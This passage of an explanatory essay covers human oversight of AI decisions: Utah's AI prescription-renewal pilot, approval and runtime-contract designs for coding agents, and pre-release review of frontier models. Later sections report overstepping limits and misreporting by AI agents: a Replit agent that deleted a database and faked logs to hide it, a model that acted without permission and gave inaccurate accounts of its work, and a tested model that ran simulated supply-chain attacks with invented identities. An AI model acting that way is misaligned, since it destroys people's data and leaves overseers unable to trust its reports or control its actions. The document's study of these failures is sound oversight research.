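The same limit on the failure rate could be acceptable for vitamin D and alarming for a blood thinner. Only five of the 192 medicines are in the class that prevents clots. If patients' requests were spread evenly over the list, doctors would see six or seven renewals from this class among the first 250. Seven renewals without a failure would show only that the failure rate for the class is probably below 35%. If doctors checked 250 renewals in each class, as the press described, and found no failures, the limit would be 1.2% for each class.

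Rare problems are unlikely to appear in the early cases. Suppose one patient in 2,000 takes a combination of medicines that the software handles badly. The chance that none of the first 250 patients takes it is (1 − 1/2,000)^250, or about 88%. For all 1,250 patients in the first two phases, the chance is still about 54%.

Phase three would also find such a fault slowly. If the software issued 2,000 renewals a month and one of them was dangerous for this reason, a 5% random sample would have a 5% chance of including it, so the doctors would need 20 months on average to find one. They could find one much sooner by choosing renewals for patients who take several medicines.

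Deliberate manipulation is even harder to measure, because the 250 patients may all be honest. Someone trying to deceive the software can try repeatedly and then share whatever works, so the past failure rate is a poor guide to the next month's. Outside testers found potential vulnerabilities under adversarial use, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page published about three months into the pilot. The office replied that safeguards make harm to typical users unlikely and that hard stops prevent the software from dispensing controlled substances. Those stops are a good safeguard against someone seeking opioids, but they don't help a patient who hides a side effect for fear of losing a medicine they depend on.

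### The first five months

The state published results in May 2026. Scaled to 1,000 requests, the percentages that Fierce Healthcare reports come to:

| Software's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew (720) | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| | First doctor wanted more information, but second approved | 43 |
| | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Pass to a doctor (280) | Doctor agreed | 193 |
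| | Doctor thought this overcautious | 87 |

The first doctor therefore agreed with 91% of the proposed renewals, and at least one of two doctors approved 97%. The higher figure favors the software because second doctors reviewed only the cases where the first had objected. If they had also reviewed the other 655 and objected to 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the renewals.

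An objection doesn't necessarily mean the renewal was dangerous. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that in the 9% of cases where the first doctor held back, the doctor wanted more information, such as laboratory results. By the time of the status page, Doctronic had rated the disagreements it reported as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The State of Utah's slides for the medical board, *Healthcare AI*, report that doctors agreed with the software as often as they agreed with each other.

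A bigger weakness is that the doctors judged each renewal on the information the software had collected. Surescripts shows which medicines a patient has picked up, but it may not show a recent kidney test or a hospital's decision to stop a drug. If the software doesn't ask about these and the patient doesn't mention them, the doctor may approve the renewal for the same reason the software did. Their agreement is then weak evidence that the renewal is safe. A pharmacist can sometimes supply the missing information. For example, Drug Topics (2026) notes that a pharmacist, unlike the software, can measure the blood pressure of a patient who takes the blood-pressure drug lisinopril.

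The reviewers also worked for Doctronic. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which would be more informative if the doctors conducting it could see full medical records.

### Objections and changes

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which learned of the agreement only after the software was live, asked the state on 20 April to suspend the pilot immediately. Its members argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical assessment, because a patient may need a different dose or have developed side effects. The American College of Physicians also opposes renewals without a doctor's review at the time. The Utah Medical Board's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that on 18 June the Federation of State Medical Boards said its guidance treats AI as a tool that assists a clinician and has no rules yet for AI that acts alone.

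State officials refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That answers the worry about phase one, but the board was mainly objecting to what comes afterwards. Officials made a better argument in their May memo, where they compared the pilot with ordinary practice. They pointed out that covering doctors often approve renewals from a queue with little individual review, and that Utah pharmacists may give an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's permission. They also conceded that a patient's full history matters most in long-term illness, which the pilot targets.

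The office proposed several changes in that memo:

- Doctronic should remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeat, from the list.
- Before renewing any of three named blood thinners, the software should ask about bleeding, interacting drugs and planned procedures, and pass any "yes" to a doctor.
- Patients on those drugs should see a doctor after about 90 days, and the software should release a renewal only with current laboratory results on file.
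- Doctronic should encourage patients to share their medical records or book a free video appointment, and record why anyone declines.

According to the state's slides, the pilot's improvements include removing one drug, improving access to records and clarifying procedures for certain drugs. These changes add checks where an error would do the most harm. Counting 250 patients cannot target checks in this way.

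The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare, though the company told ABC News in July that it expected to automate renewals fully soon. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October the state's experiment also included pilots by Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion renews psychiatric medicines, and its first phase also covers 250 requests.

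### Who is liable

The agreement waives certain professional-licensing penalties, including some for a doctor whose only role is being the named prescriber. It leaves an injured patient free to sue Doctronic. However, in its terms of service, the company stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees.

In Shavell's model, a firm that can lose only $200 has almost no financial reason to prevent a $100,000 injury. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap, and its slides list updated terms among the changes. Doctronic also says it has malpractice insurance for the software. Michelle Mello, a health-law scholar at Stanford, says in Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* that courts have not yet worked out liability for such errors.

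### Approving later changes in advance

Updates to the software can make earlier evidence out of date, as they did with Waymo's cars. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. Suppose a tuned version approves all 87 overcautious cases in the table, but also 10 of the 193 that needed a doctor. About 10% of its new approvals would be mistakes, but those mistakes would make up only 1.2% of all its approvals.

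The agreement allows Doctronic to update its safety settings and use clinical outcomes in training. It does not specify which updates would require doctors to start checking renewals again before they are issued. According to TechTarget, Mello warns that vendors may significantly change a tool after it is adopted without facing the same scrutiny again.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has a more precise way to handle updates. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Under a power that Congress confirmed in 2022, the FDA can instead authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer may then make the changes in the plan without applying again. The FDA's guidance for devices that use AI recommends three parts:

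- a description of the planned changes
- a protocol for making them, which covers the data, retraining, tests, pass marks and release of each update
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The plan for a hypothetical program that detects strokes on brain scans might let the manufacturer release a version retrained for a new scanner, but only if it still detects at least 95% of strokes in a fixed test. Teaching the program to find tumours would fall outside the plan because it would change what the device is for. An update that skipped the required tests would also fall outside the plan, even if the change was otherwise permitted. Changes outside the plan are subject to the ordinary rules, which require a new authorisation for significant changes.

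A plan limits changes to the device, not its individual outputs. A version that passes the 95% test can still miss five strokes in 100, and a radiologist has to catch them. In Utah's first phase, doctors check each output, but the agreement leaves most software changes undefined. That gap will matter more if doctors come to see only 5–10% of renewals.

It is unclear whether Doctronic needs the FDA's authorisation. Its executives regard the software as part of medical practice, which states regulate, but some experts told ABC News that it now falls under the FDA's authority. Either way, Utah could borrow the idea of a plan. Adding injectable drugs, which the company hopes to do, would require fresh approval and a new period of checks. For a smaller update, Doctronic could run the old and new versions on the same stored requests, and doctors could examine every case that only the new version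 would approve. In the tuning example, they would check 97 cases and could find all 10 mistakes. A random 10% sample of the new version's 817 approvals would take 82 checks and include an average of one of those mistakes.

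## Asking a person to approve each action of a coding agent

The doctors in Utah's pilot review one kind of decision, once per request. A coding agent, which writes and repairs software, may take dozens of different actions to finish one task. Many of these agents ask for permission before some actions, and the person who answers is usually the developer who set the task.

Suppose a developer asks an agent to find out why an online shop refunds the wrong amount of tax. The agent reads the code, edits two files and runs the tests. Its next steps would be to delete an old file, publish the corrected code to the company's shared repository and send an error report to another firm. The developer could require approval for every step, or only for those that would be hard to undo.

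### Which actions someone can undo

*Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) proposes a set of permissions for an agent that repairs a bug. The agent works in a sandbox, a closed-off environment with no network connection, and can reach only the project's folder. It can read, search and edit files and run the tests without asking. It needs a person's approval to delete anything, publish to a shared repository or send data over a network. Commercial agents may have different defaults.

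The middle column below is a rough guide to what a developer could put right afterwards.

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Approval under the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a file | There is nothing to restore, but the contents could leak later | No |
| Editing code | Yes, if an earlier version exists | No, within set folders |
| Running the tests | Usually, if the sandbox contains the effects | No |
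| Deleting a file | Only if a copy exists | Yes |
| Publishing to a shared repository | Partly, since colleagues may already have used the code | Yes |
| Sending data to another firm | No | Yes |

Commands are the hardest requests to classify because one short line can start a program that does almost anything. Even the tests run code that the agent has just written, so leaving test runs unreviewed is reasonable only because the sandbox limits what that code can reach.

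Databases need particular care. Ng and colleagues describe a coding agent on the Replit platform that deleted a database during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything. It also created 4,000 fake users and false logs that concealed the deletion. Reversing a deletion like this depends on the backups, and details about them may not be included in a permission request. Among other checks, Ng and colleagues suggest having software use a saved copy to confirm that someone could reverse a database change within ten minutes, which seems better than asking a developer to guess.

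### The case for review during the run

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that nobody can list an agent's possible action sequences in advance. Users choose agents because they don't have to spell out each step. An agent that picks one of ten actions at each of 20 steps has 10^20 possible sequences, and a real agent has far more than ten choices. Testing long sequences also costs much more than testing single answers.

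Reviewing only the finished work is not enough either. The agent could correct the tax code perfectly after sending customer records to the wrong firm, and the corrected code would not show that the records had been sent. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that someone has to assess the agent's actions while it runs.

Testing cannot cover every sequence of actions, but this doesn't show that a person has to review each action. A sandbox with no network connection prevents data from leaving in all 10^20 sequences, including those nobody thought of. The spending cap on the purchasing agent worked the same way. A person is most useful where a fixed limit would also block something the task needs, such as publishing the finished code.

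Ng and colleagues want software to do most of this checking. Their "runtime contract" is a set of conditions enforced by the harness, the software that connects a model to files, commands and networks. The harness blocks dangerous actions and does not accept a task as finished until the record of the run contains evidence that someone can check without trusting the model.

For the tax repair, that record would need to contain:

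- the exact edit to the code
- the command that ran the developer's own tests
- the test results
- a saved version of the code that links the edit to those results

The agent's statement that it has corrected the tax does not count as evidence. On this view, a reviewer should judge a run's safety together with its record, because the same model could behave well in one run and badly in the next.

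The record also needs protection against later changes. Each entry e_i gets a fingerprint, a short code that software calculates from the entry and the fingerprint before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_{i−1}).

If someone alters entry 12 in a record of 60, the fingerprints of that entry and the 48 after it no longer match, so a reviewer can detect the change. The fingerprints don't show whether the action in entry 12 was wise.

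### The evidence for a runtime contract

Ng and colleagues support their argument with four audits of public material. The largest collection of failures contains 52 incidents involving AI agents and language models between March 2016 and January 2026. The researchers gathered them from academic papers, security disclosures, news reports and incident databases, then judged whether a harness with several layers of protection could have prevented each one. They classed 40 as fully preventable and 11 as partly preventable. The remaining incident involved CICERO, Meta's game-playing system, where they thought the main problem was the system's internal goals.

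Those figures probably make prevention look easier than it is, because once people know how an incident happened, they can usually think of a filter that would have stopped it. The survey also doesn't count how many harmless actions the same filter would have blocked. Ng and colleagues present the survey as evidence of a recurring pattern, not as proof of what would have prevented each incident.

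The second audit covers 32 cases, one of them disputed, in which a system claimed that its work was complete or correct and the known facts showed otherwise. To include an undisputed case, the researchers required two independent sources. They then identified the least evidence that would have exposed the false claim:

| Missing evidence | Cases |
|---|---|
| A check that a cited source exists | 8 |
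| Captured logs | 8 |
| A test run | 7 |
| A person's approval | 5 |
| The state of an outside system | 3 |
| A screenshot | 1 |

In 27 of the 32 cases, the missing evidence was something other than a person's approval, and software could probably have collected most of it. But evidence collected at the end of a run comes too late to prevent a destructive action. In the Replit case, a check for this evidence might have exposed the false logs, but only after the database had been deleted. Ng and colleagues acknowledge that only a permission, a sandbox or a person's approval beforehand could have prevented the deletion.

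The paper also examined the public documentation of 12 agent systems. Eleven systems captured the output of the agent's tools and nine captured changes to files, but only two documented a rule that withheld acceptance until the evidence was available. One was GitHub Copilot's coding agent, which relies on the developers' own automated tests, and the other was OSWorld, which is a benchmark rather than a deployed product. Companies may have checks that they don't describe publicly, so the true number could be higher.

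The last audit searched the titles of 28,560 papers from three large AI conferences between 2023 and 2025. It found roughly 8 to 12 times as many papers about making models safe through training as about controls during use. This is some evidence that researchers neglect controls during use, but it doesn't show which approach works better.

Tests can also mislead, because a record that they passed doesn't prove that they covered the right things. Ng and colleagues cite a study of repairs that had passed the usual tests on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real programming problems. When researchers ran more of the developers' tests, 7.8% of these repairs failed.

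### How well people review

A permission request helps only if the developer considers it properly. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. The developer is also both the reviewer and the person who wants the task finished, and these roles conflict because every careful check delays the task.

Long use of agents may make this worse. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that people lose the skills they need to take over from a machine because the machine usually does the work. A developer who seldom writes code may find it harder to see what is wrong with an agent's edit. Mitchell and colleagues suggest pauses that make reviewers think, interfaces that help them follow the agent's run, and staff rotation. Their argument draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and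 AI use, so it gives good reasons to expect fatigue but doesn't measure how much occurs when people approve a coding agent's actions.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked developers what they actually do. They interviewed 17 people in July and August 2025, for about an hour each. Twelve used agents daily, and 13 had at least seven years of programming experience. The developers rarely watched an agent while it worked. Most preferred to prepare instructions, agree a plan with the agent and review the code afterwards, and they had developed four shortcuts for that review:

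- They treated the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code and the agent's explanations for anything odd.
- They trusted the agent on subjects they did not know well.

One participant released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier. They reviewed every line and thought the code looked legitimate, but they may not have known how to recognize a serious mistake in that language. Another participant said they read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked. Developers gave agents more freedom on prototypes than on software that other systems depended on.

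Dhanorkar and colleagues suspect that participants seldom watched their agents work because they gave them small tasks that finished quickly. Developers who now delegate longer tasks may behave differently. Twelve of the 17 participants worked at Microsoft, as the researchers did. The study did not measure how many errors participants missed. Mitchell and colleagues cite the study repeatedly, and Samir Passi co-wrote both papers, so the study is not independent support for theirs.

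Usage data cover more people but explain less about them. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of agent autonomy that included Claude Code, its coding agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, reports that experienced users turned on automatic approval more often than newer ones but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have learned to save their attention for moments when something looks wrong, or they may interrupt more because they let the agent attempt more. An interruption shows that a user noticed a problem, but the data cannot show how many problems nobody noticed.

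*From Delegation to Action Approval* also distinguishes reviewing the code an agent writes from reviewing the actions it takes, whose effects may never appear in the code. According to the paper, little is known about whether developers who review code carefully also review actions carefully.

An experiment could test this by mixing known bad requests with ordinary ones and counting how many of the bad ones the developers refuse. There seems to be no such published result for people who supervise coding agents. The closest figures come from *Shall We Approve?* (2026), which tested approval software.

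On a set of tasks called SABER, agents with no approval step caused harm in 19.7% of tasks. Five approval programs that judged requests only from text reduced this to between 14.8% and 18.8%. They missed harm that the text did not mention, such as harm caused by a script that a command started. The researchers' own program, CAPER, also considers a report of what the command would do, and it reduced the rate to 6.7%.

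A second test paired each dangerous task with a safe one that involved a corresponding command:

| Approval program | Dangerous commands blocked | Safe commands blocked |
|---|---|---|
| TS-Guard | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| CAPER with the effects report | 84.3% | 1.0% |

TS-Guard could not distinguish the two kinds of command. Without the effects report, CAPER's approver blocked 61.8% of the safe commands, so the report removed nearly all of these false alarms. A developer who sees only the text of a command probably has similar difficulty. A request that reads "this will delete 14 files, three of which have no saved copy" would be easier to judge than the command itself.

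Software like this could also reduce the number of requests a person has to review. Suppose ten commands in 10,000 are dangerous. At CAPER's rates, the software would block about eight of them and about 100 safe ones. A developer who reviewed only the blocked commands would see about 108 requests instead of 10,000. But more than nine in ten of those would be safe, so the developer might get used to approving them. About two dangerous commands would also run without review.

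### Deciding before the agent starts

*Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) argues that approving each action is the wrong default for an agent. The agent saves little work if a person has to approve everything, but if the person only looks at overall patterns afterwards, some of the harm has already happened. The paper therefore places much of the human judgement before the run, when someone specifies the task and its limits.

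The main example is an agent that manages a research leader's email. Each time it declines a meeting, it has a sensible reason, either that the slot is taken or that the request came at short notice. But students tend to ask at short notice, so over a week the agent turns away mostly students, and the leader neglects a duty to supervise them. The same agent forwards an unpublished manuscript to half a dozen people, each of whom had a good reason to ask for it. Together, those emails spread confidential work far more widely than its owner would allow.

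Small changes to software can add up in the same way. Suppose a coding agent makes 30 edits over a month, each of which slows the shop's website by 2%. A reviewer might reasonably accept any one of them. Together they multiply the loading time by

1.02^30 ≈ 1.81,

so the website becomes 81% slower. In other cases the harm comes from a combination. The agent might read a file of customer details to understand the tax error, which is acceptable, and later send another firm an error report, which is also acceptable unless it includes those details. A developer who judges the second request alone may not remember the first.

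Baum and colleagues explain this by distinguishing proximal reasons, which concern a single action, from distal reasons, which are broader plans and commitments. For example, "this slot is taken" is a proximal reason to decline a meeting, and the duty to supervise students is a distal reason to find another slot. Following the philosophical literature on human control, they say that a system tracks a reason if its behaviour would change when the reason changed. A developer could test this in a sandbox by changing the instruction about customer data and checking whether the agent handles the data differently.

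The person in charge writes the distal reasons into what they call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content. For the tax repair, it might include:

- **Purposes:** Correct the tax on refunds, and leave the rest of the checkout alone.
- **Boundaries:** Edit only the refund code and its tests, and stay out of the live database.
- **Considerations:** Keep customer details inside the company, and prefer changes that colleagues can easily understand.
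- **Reasons to stop and ask:** The repair needs new outside software, or the agent's edits have slowed the website by more than 5% in total.

The limit on total slowdown would stop the agent at the third edit that adds a 2% slowdown, since the total would then be about 6% (1.02^3 ≈ 1.06). No reviewer would have to remember the earlier edits. After each run, the developer reads the record for harm that the agenda did not cover and revises the agenda.

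Baum and colleagues accept that nobody can write down everything that matters, so they want the agenda to change with experience. But revising the agenda only helps later runs, which is too late if the agent has already deleted the only copy of a database. Irreversible actions therefore need a firm limit or an approval request even when the agenda seems complete.

A written limit also has to affect what the agent can do. Baum and colleagues say an agenda without a mechanism that makes the agent respond to it is only a statement of intent. Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is a practical problem. One developer said an agent sometimes follows instructions and sometimes goes off on a tangent, and others had hardly changed the default settings. A sandbox with no connection to the live database is a much stronger limit than an instruction to stay out of it.

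The proposal also makes the person who sets the agenda answerable for the results, even if they were not at fault, because they had the earlier chance to take precautions. This is reasonable for someone who chose the agent and could restrict it. It seems harsh on a developer like the one who told Dhanorkar and colleagues that another team had probably chosen and configured the model. Baum and colleagues partly allow for this by distinguishing between failing to specify a limit, failing to translate it into controls, failing to comply with it and failing to inspect the results, since different people could be responsible for each.

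### Asking at a few chosen points

Advance limits and approval requests can work together, as Baum and colleagues intend. In practice, it is hard to decide when the agent should ask. More than 100 contributors from 13 countries agreed in Singapore in 2026 that people cannot approve every action when an agent runs for a long time. They recommended that humans make decisions at defined points, depending on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. As in Utah's pilot, an agent that proves reliable could need fewer approvals over time.

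Singapore's framework for AI agents lists four occasions for approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and any boundary the user has set. In the tax example, the agent would ask for approval before sending the error report, but not before each edit. Unusual behaviour is the hardest of the four to define, because an agent may also behave unusually when it finds a clever repair.

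The four-question test by Koch and Wellbrock, which sorted the rules for the purchasing agent, can also help to decide which of a coding agent's rules software should enforce during the run. It might give these results:

| Rule | Main difficulty | Suitable check |
|---|---|---|
| Send no files outside the company | Few, if the harness controls the network | Block the action, or ask first |
| Copy no licensed code without permission | A match may take too long to confirm during the run | Audit the saved code |
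| Write code that colleagues can maintain | People disagree about what this requires | Review by a developer |
| Use a model that its maker trained lawfully | The run contains no evidence of this | Choose the supplier carefully |

Koch and Wellbrock add that a rule unsuited to enforcement during the run is often misplaced and may work well elsewhere. Asking a developer to approve each edit as "maintainable" would cause many interruptions and produce few consistent answers. One review of the whole change would be more useful.

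They also list the minimum that a system should record for any action with outside effects. For the error report, the record would include who authorised the agent, which rule applied, the state of the system beforehand, the report's exact contents and recipient, and the developer's decision. An investigator could then check whether the agent sent the same report that the developer had approved, which would be impossible with a log containing only the word "approved".

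None of these proposals says how much review is enough. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, offer a way to calculate it. READY, a method from the AI company Scale AI, looks for the cheapest oversight policy that makes the agent and its reviewers reliable enough together. In the simplest version, the agent finishes its work and the policy either accepts the result or sends it to a person. If c is the share accepted without review, a is the share of those that are right, and h is the share of reviewed cases that end up right, the overall reliability is

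R = c × a + (1 − c) × h.

Suppose an agent repairs 80% of bugs correctly and a company wants 90% of its final repairs to be right. The company accepts the 60% of repairs that the agent is most confident about and sends the other 40% to developers. If 90% of the accepted repairs are right and the developers succeed with 95% of the rest, the share of final repairs that are right is R = 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.95 = 92%. If the company instead accepted the same number of repairs at random, developers would review just as many, but only 80% of the accepted repairs would be right and R would be 86%, below the target.

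Chatrath and colleagues found a difference of this kind when they tested 16 agent systems on 750 audits of patient records. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right in 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 in 72.5%. To reach a 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. Over 1,000 cases, people would do 96 fewer reviews with Sonnet 5.

A policy can look good by luck on the cases used to choose it. READY therefore fixes the policy and tests it on held-out cases, which played no part in the choice. The policy passes only if the lower end of the confidence range for its success rate is above the target. For the invented company, a 92% success rate in 100 new cases would give a lower limit of about 87.5%, which is below the 90% target. At that success rate, it would take about 500 cases to show with 95% confidence that the policy exceeds the target. If the policy fails,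 the company cannot adjust it and retest it on the same cases.

A review at the end of the task suits a repair that waits in a sandbox until someone accepts it, but not the error report, because the review can't take back what the agent has already sent. READY can also cover approvals during a run, but each answer changes what the agent does next, so testers have to run or simulate every policy separately. The basic reliability figure also counts a misspelt label and a deleted database as one failure each. Chatrath and colleagues allow for an extra limit on severe losses, and a company that gives agents access to live systems should probably set one.

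The calculation depends heavily on h. Chatrath and colleagues allow testers to assume a value for h if no measurements exist, and to report the lowest value at which the policy would still pass. In the invented example, developers would have to get at least 90% of the reviewed repairs right, before any allowance for sampling error. A company could measure h by planting known faults, as it could for the clerk who checks purchases, provided the developers have their normal workload.

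## Review of frontier models before public release

A developer who sets up a coding agent can choose its sandbox and approval rules, but almost never trains the model inside it. The model usually comes from one of a few companies, and thousands of other agents may use it. Governments therefore focus mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and on when a company first offers one to outsiders.

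### Why release became the usual moment

One reason to review a model before release is that it can cost less than checking agents' actions later. Suppose a thorough examination of a model costs €10 million, and users then give the model a billion tasks. The examination costs one cent per task, while paying a clerk €0.25 to check a single action in each task would cost €250 million. Correcting a fault before release also corrects it for every agent that will run on the model.

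Another reason is that a company cannot reverse some releases. A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves. Once a company publishes them, anyone can copy and retrain them, and no later order will retrieve the copies. In October 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, looked at biological models with published weights. It found that removing dangerous material from the training data was an effective safeguard, but that further training might undo it. A reviewer of published weights therefore has to consider what other people could turn the model into.

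Many companies keep a model's weights on their own computers and sell access over the internet. They can correct or withdraw the model later, so the review before release matters less than it does for published weights, though it is still the last review before the public can use the model.

Releasing a model also resembles selling an ordinary product. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, a January 2025 essay from a research organisation that evaluates AI models, mentions crash tests for cars, choking tests for toys and clinical trials for medical devices. These tests come before sale because the main risk is to the customer. METR doubts that the main risk from powerful AI is to the customer.

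### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act (2024) has a chapter on general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice from 2025 sets out one way to comply with it. California's SB 53 (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, applies from 1 January 2027. The US federal government relies on agreements with companies and on a voluntary framework for cybersecurity tests.

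| Regime | What triggers review | What it examines | Does internal use count? | Later changes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Supplying the model on the EU market, with earlier notice once training is large enough | Severe risks, through tests by the company and usually by outsiders | Yes, if the company also sells the model. Mostly not, if it never does | The company updates its report when its safety argument no longer holds |
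| California's SB 53 | Making a new model available to third parties | Catastrophic risks, as the company assesses them | Yes, under separate duties | A new report for a "substantially modified" version |
| New York's RAISE Act | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California | Much as in California |
| US testing agreements | A company's consent to share a model | Risks to national security | Possibly, since testers can see unreleased models | No rule announced |
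| US framework of August 2026 | A company's decision to take part before release | Hacking ability | Apparently not | No rule announced |

None of these regimes requires a company to get government permission before releasing a model. The EU comes closest. Its strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training takes more than 10^25 computing operations. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that figure or learning that it will, so the notice can arrive while the model is still in training. It must also test the model, including with deliberate attacks, and reduce the risks it finds. A company that has signed the code normally sends the Commission's AI Office a report by the time of release, explaining why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine companies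 and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

SB 53 relies more on public disclosure. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and the developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases the model. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion of damage. They must follow their own published safety framework, but a company with a lenient framework could publish worrying results and still release the model.

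The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments in 2026 removed that ban and brought the text close to California's. However, New York requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days.

California and the EU both have weak rules on later changes to a model. California leaves each large developer to decide, and explain, when a version counts as "substantially modified", much as British trading firms define a material change for themselves. In the EU, a company that alters another company's model generally takes on the original developer's duties if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. That threshold is easy to apply, but it is a poor measure of danger because someone could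 remove a model's safeguards with a tiny fraction of that computing power.

The American government tests models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had already signed with Anthropic and OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models*, CAISI had run more than 40 evaluations by then, some on unreleased models, and companies had supplied versions with weaker safeguards. Those versions let testers measure what a model could do if someone got past its protections. The White House completed a separate framework in August, following an executive order of 2 June. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that companies can choose whether to take part.

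Measuring a model's hacking ability shows what damage it could do if someone misused it, but not whether it would attack something nobody asked it to attack. Two results from autumn 2026 concern the second question.

### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI planned to add GPT-6.1 Astra to ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, in October 2026, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the release because of its own test results. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the model sometimes carried on with a task without asking the user for permission, and relied on outside tools when this was unsafe. The model also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

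Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had improved in another respect, as it was less prone to "model laziness", or stopping before a task was complete. These two results may be connected. Developers train coding agents to look for another way when a command fails, because an agent that gives up each time is not much use. But an agent that has learned to persist may treat a refused permission the same way.

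This failure also matters for coding agents. When no software forces an agent to request approval, the user relies on the model to recognise that it should ask and to report honestly afterwards. GPT-6.1 Astra did neither reliably.

The cancellation is good evidence that review before release can stop a model, even one that a company wants to sell. The standard the model failed is less clear, because OpenAI does not appear to have published the number of tests, the failure rates or a pass mark. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's assessment that the successor performed about as well as the older GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. Poor reporting had been one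 of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1. The successor's fault may be much milder, but without a published pass mark, nobody outside the company can tell whether the model improved or OpenAI lowered its standard. Utah's prescribing pilot has the same weakness.

### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

Before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, AISI tested whether the model would carry out supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker hides malicious code in software that other people will download. Models had recently made such attacks on real open-source projects during cybersecurity tests, including one run by AISI.

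The design placed the model where it would be most tempted:

- **The task:** Astra had to solve a difficult hacking exercise, and its earlier attempts had apparently failed.
- **The opportunity:** Internet access seemed to be on by accident, so the model could try to reach targets outside the exercise.
- **The simulation:** Other language models invented the reply to every command. Astra could not reach any real network or person.
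- **The safeguards:** AISI switched off the classifiers, separate programs that normally block dangerous hacking.

Many runs began with a summary of earlier work, like the ones agents receive when a long task no longer fits in their memory. *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (2026), AISI's technical report, explains that this let testers study a late stage of a long task without running all of it. Nearly all runs used the model's highest reasoning effort.

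Astra completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of runs. The rate was 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, and zero for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. AISI ran fewer tests on GPT-5.5, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*, so its rate of zero is less certain.

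Astra often asked for permission before acting, which neither earlier model did. Asking is a safeguard only if someone is there to refuse, and Astra received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which reports on the model's tests and safeguards, includes earlier AISI results in which clearer instructions made the behaviour much less common. It appeared in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention internet access, and in two of 500 when they ruled out access more explicitly. This fall of about 97% supports the idea of writing down an agent's boundaries before it starts. But at the lower rate, a company would still see about four cases in every 1,000 runs, and these would add up quickly if it ran such tests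 all day.

AISI made the simulation more realistic after its earlier tests, which may explain much of the difference in results. The later figure of 29.2% therefore does not mean that Astra got worse.

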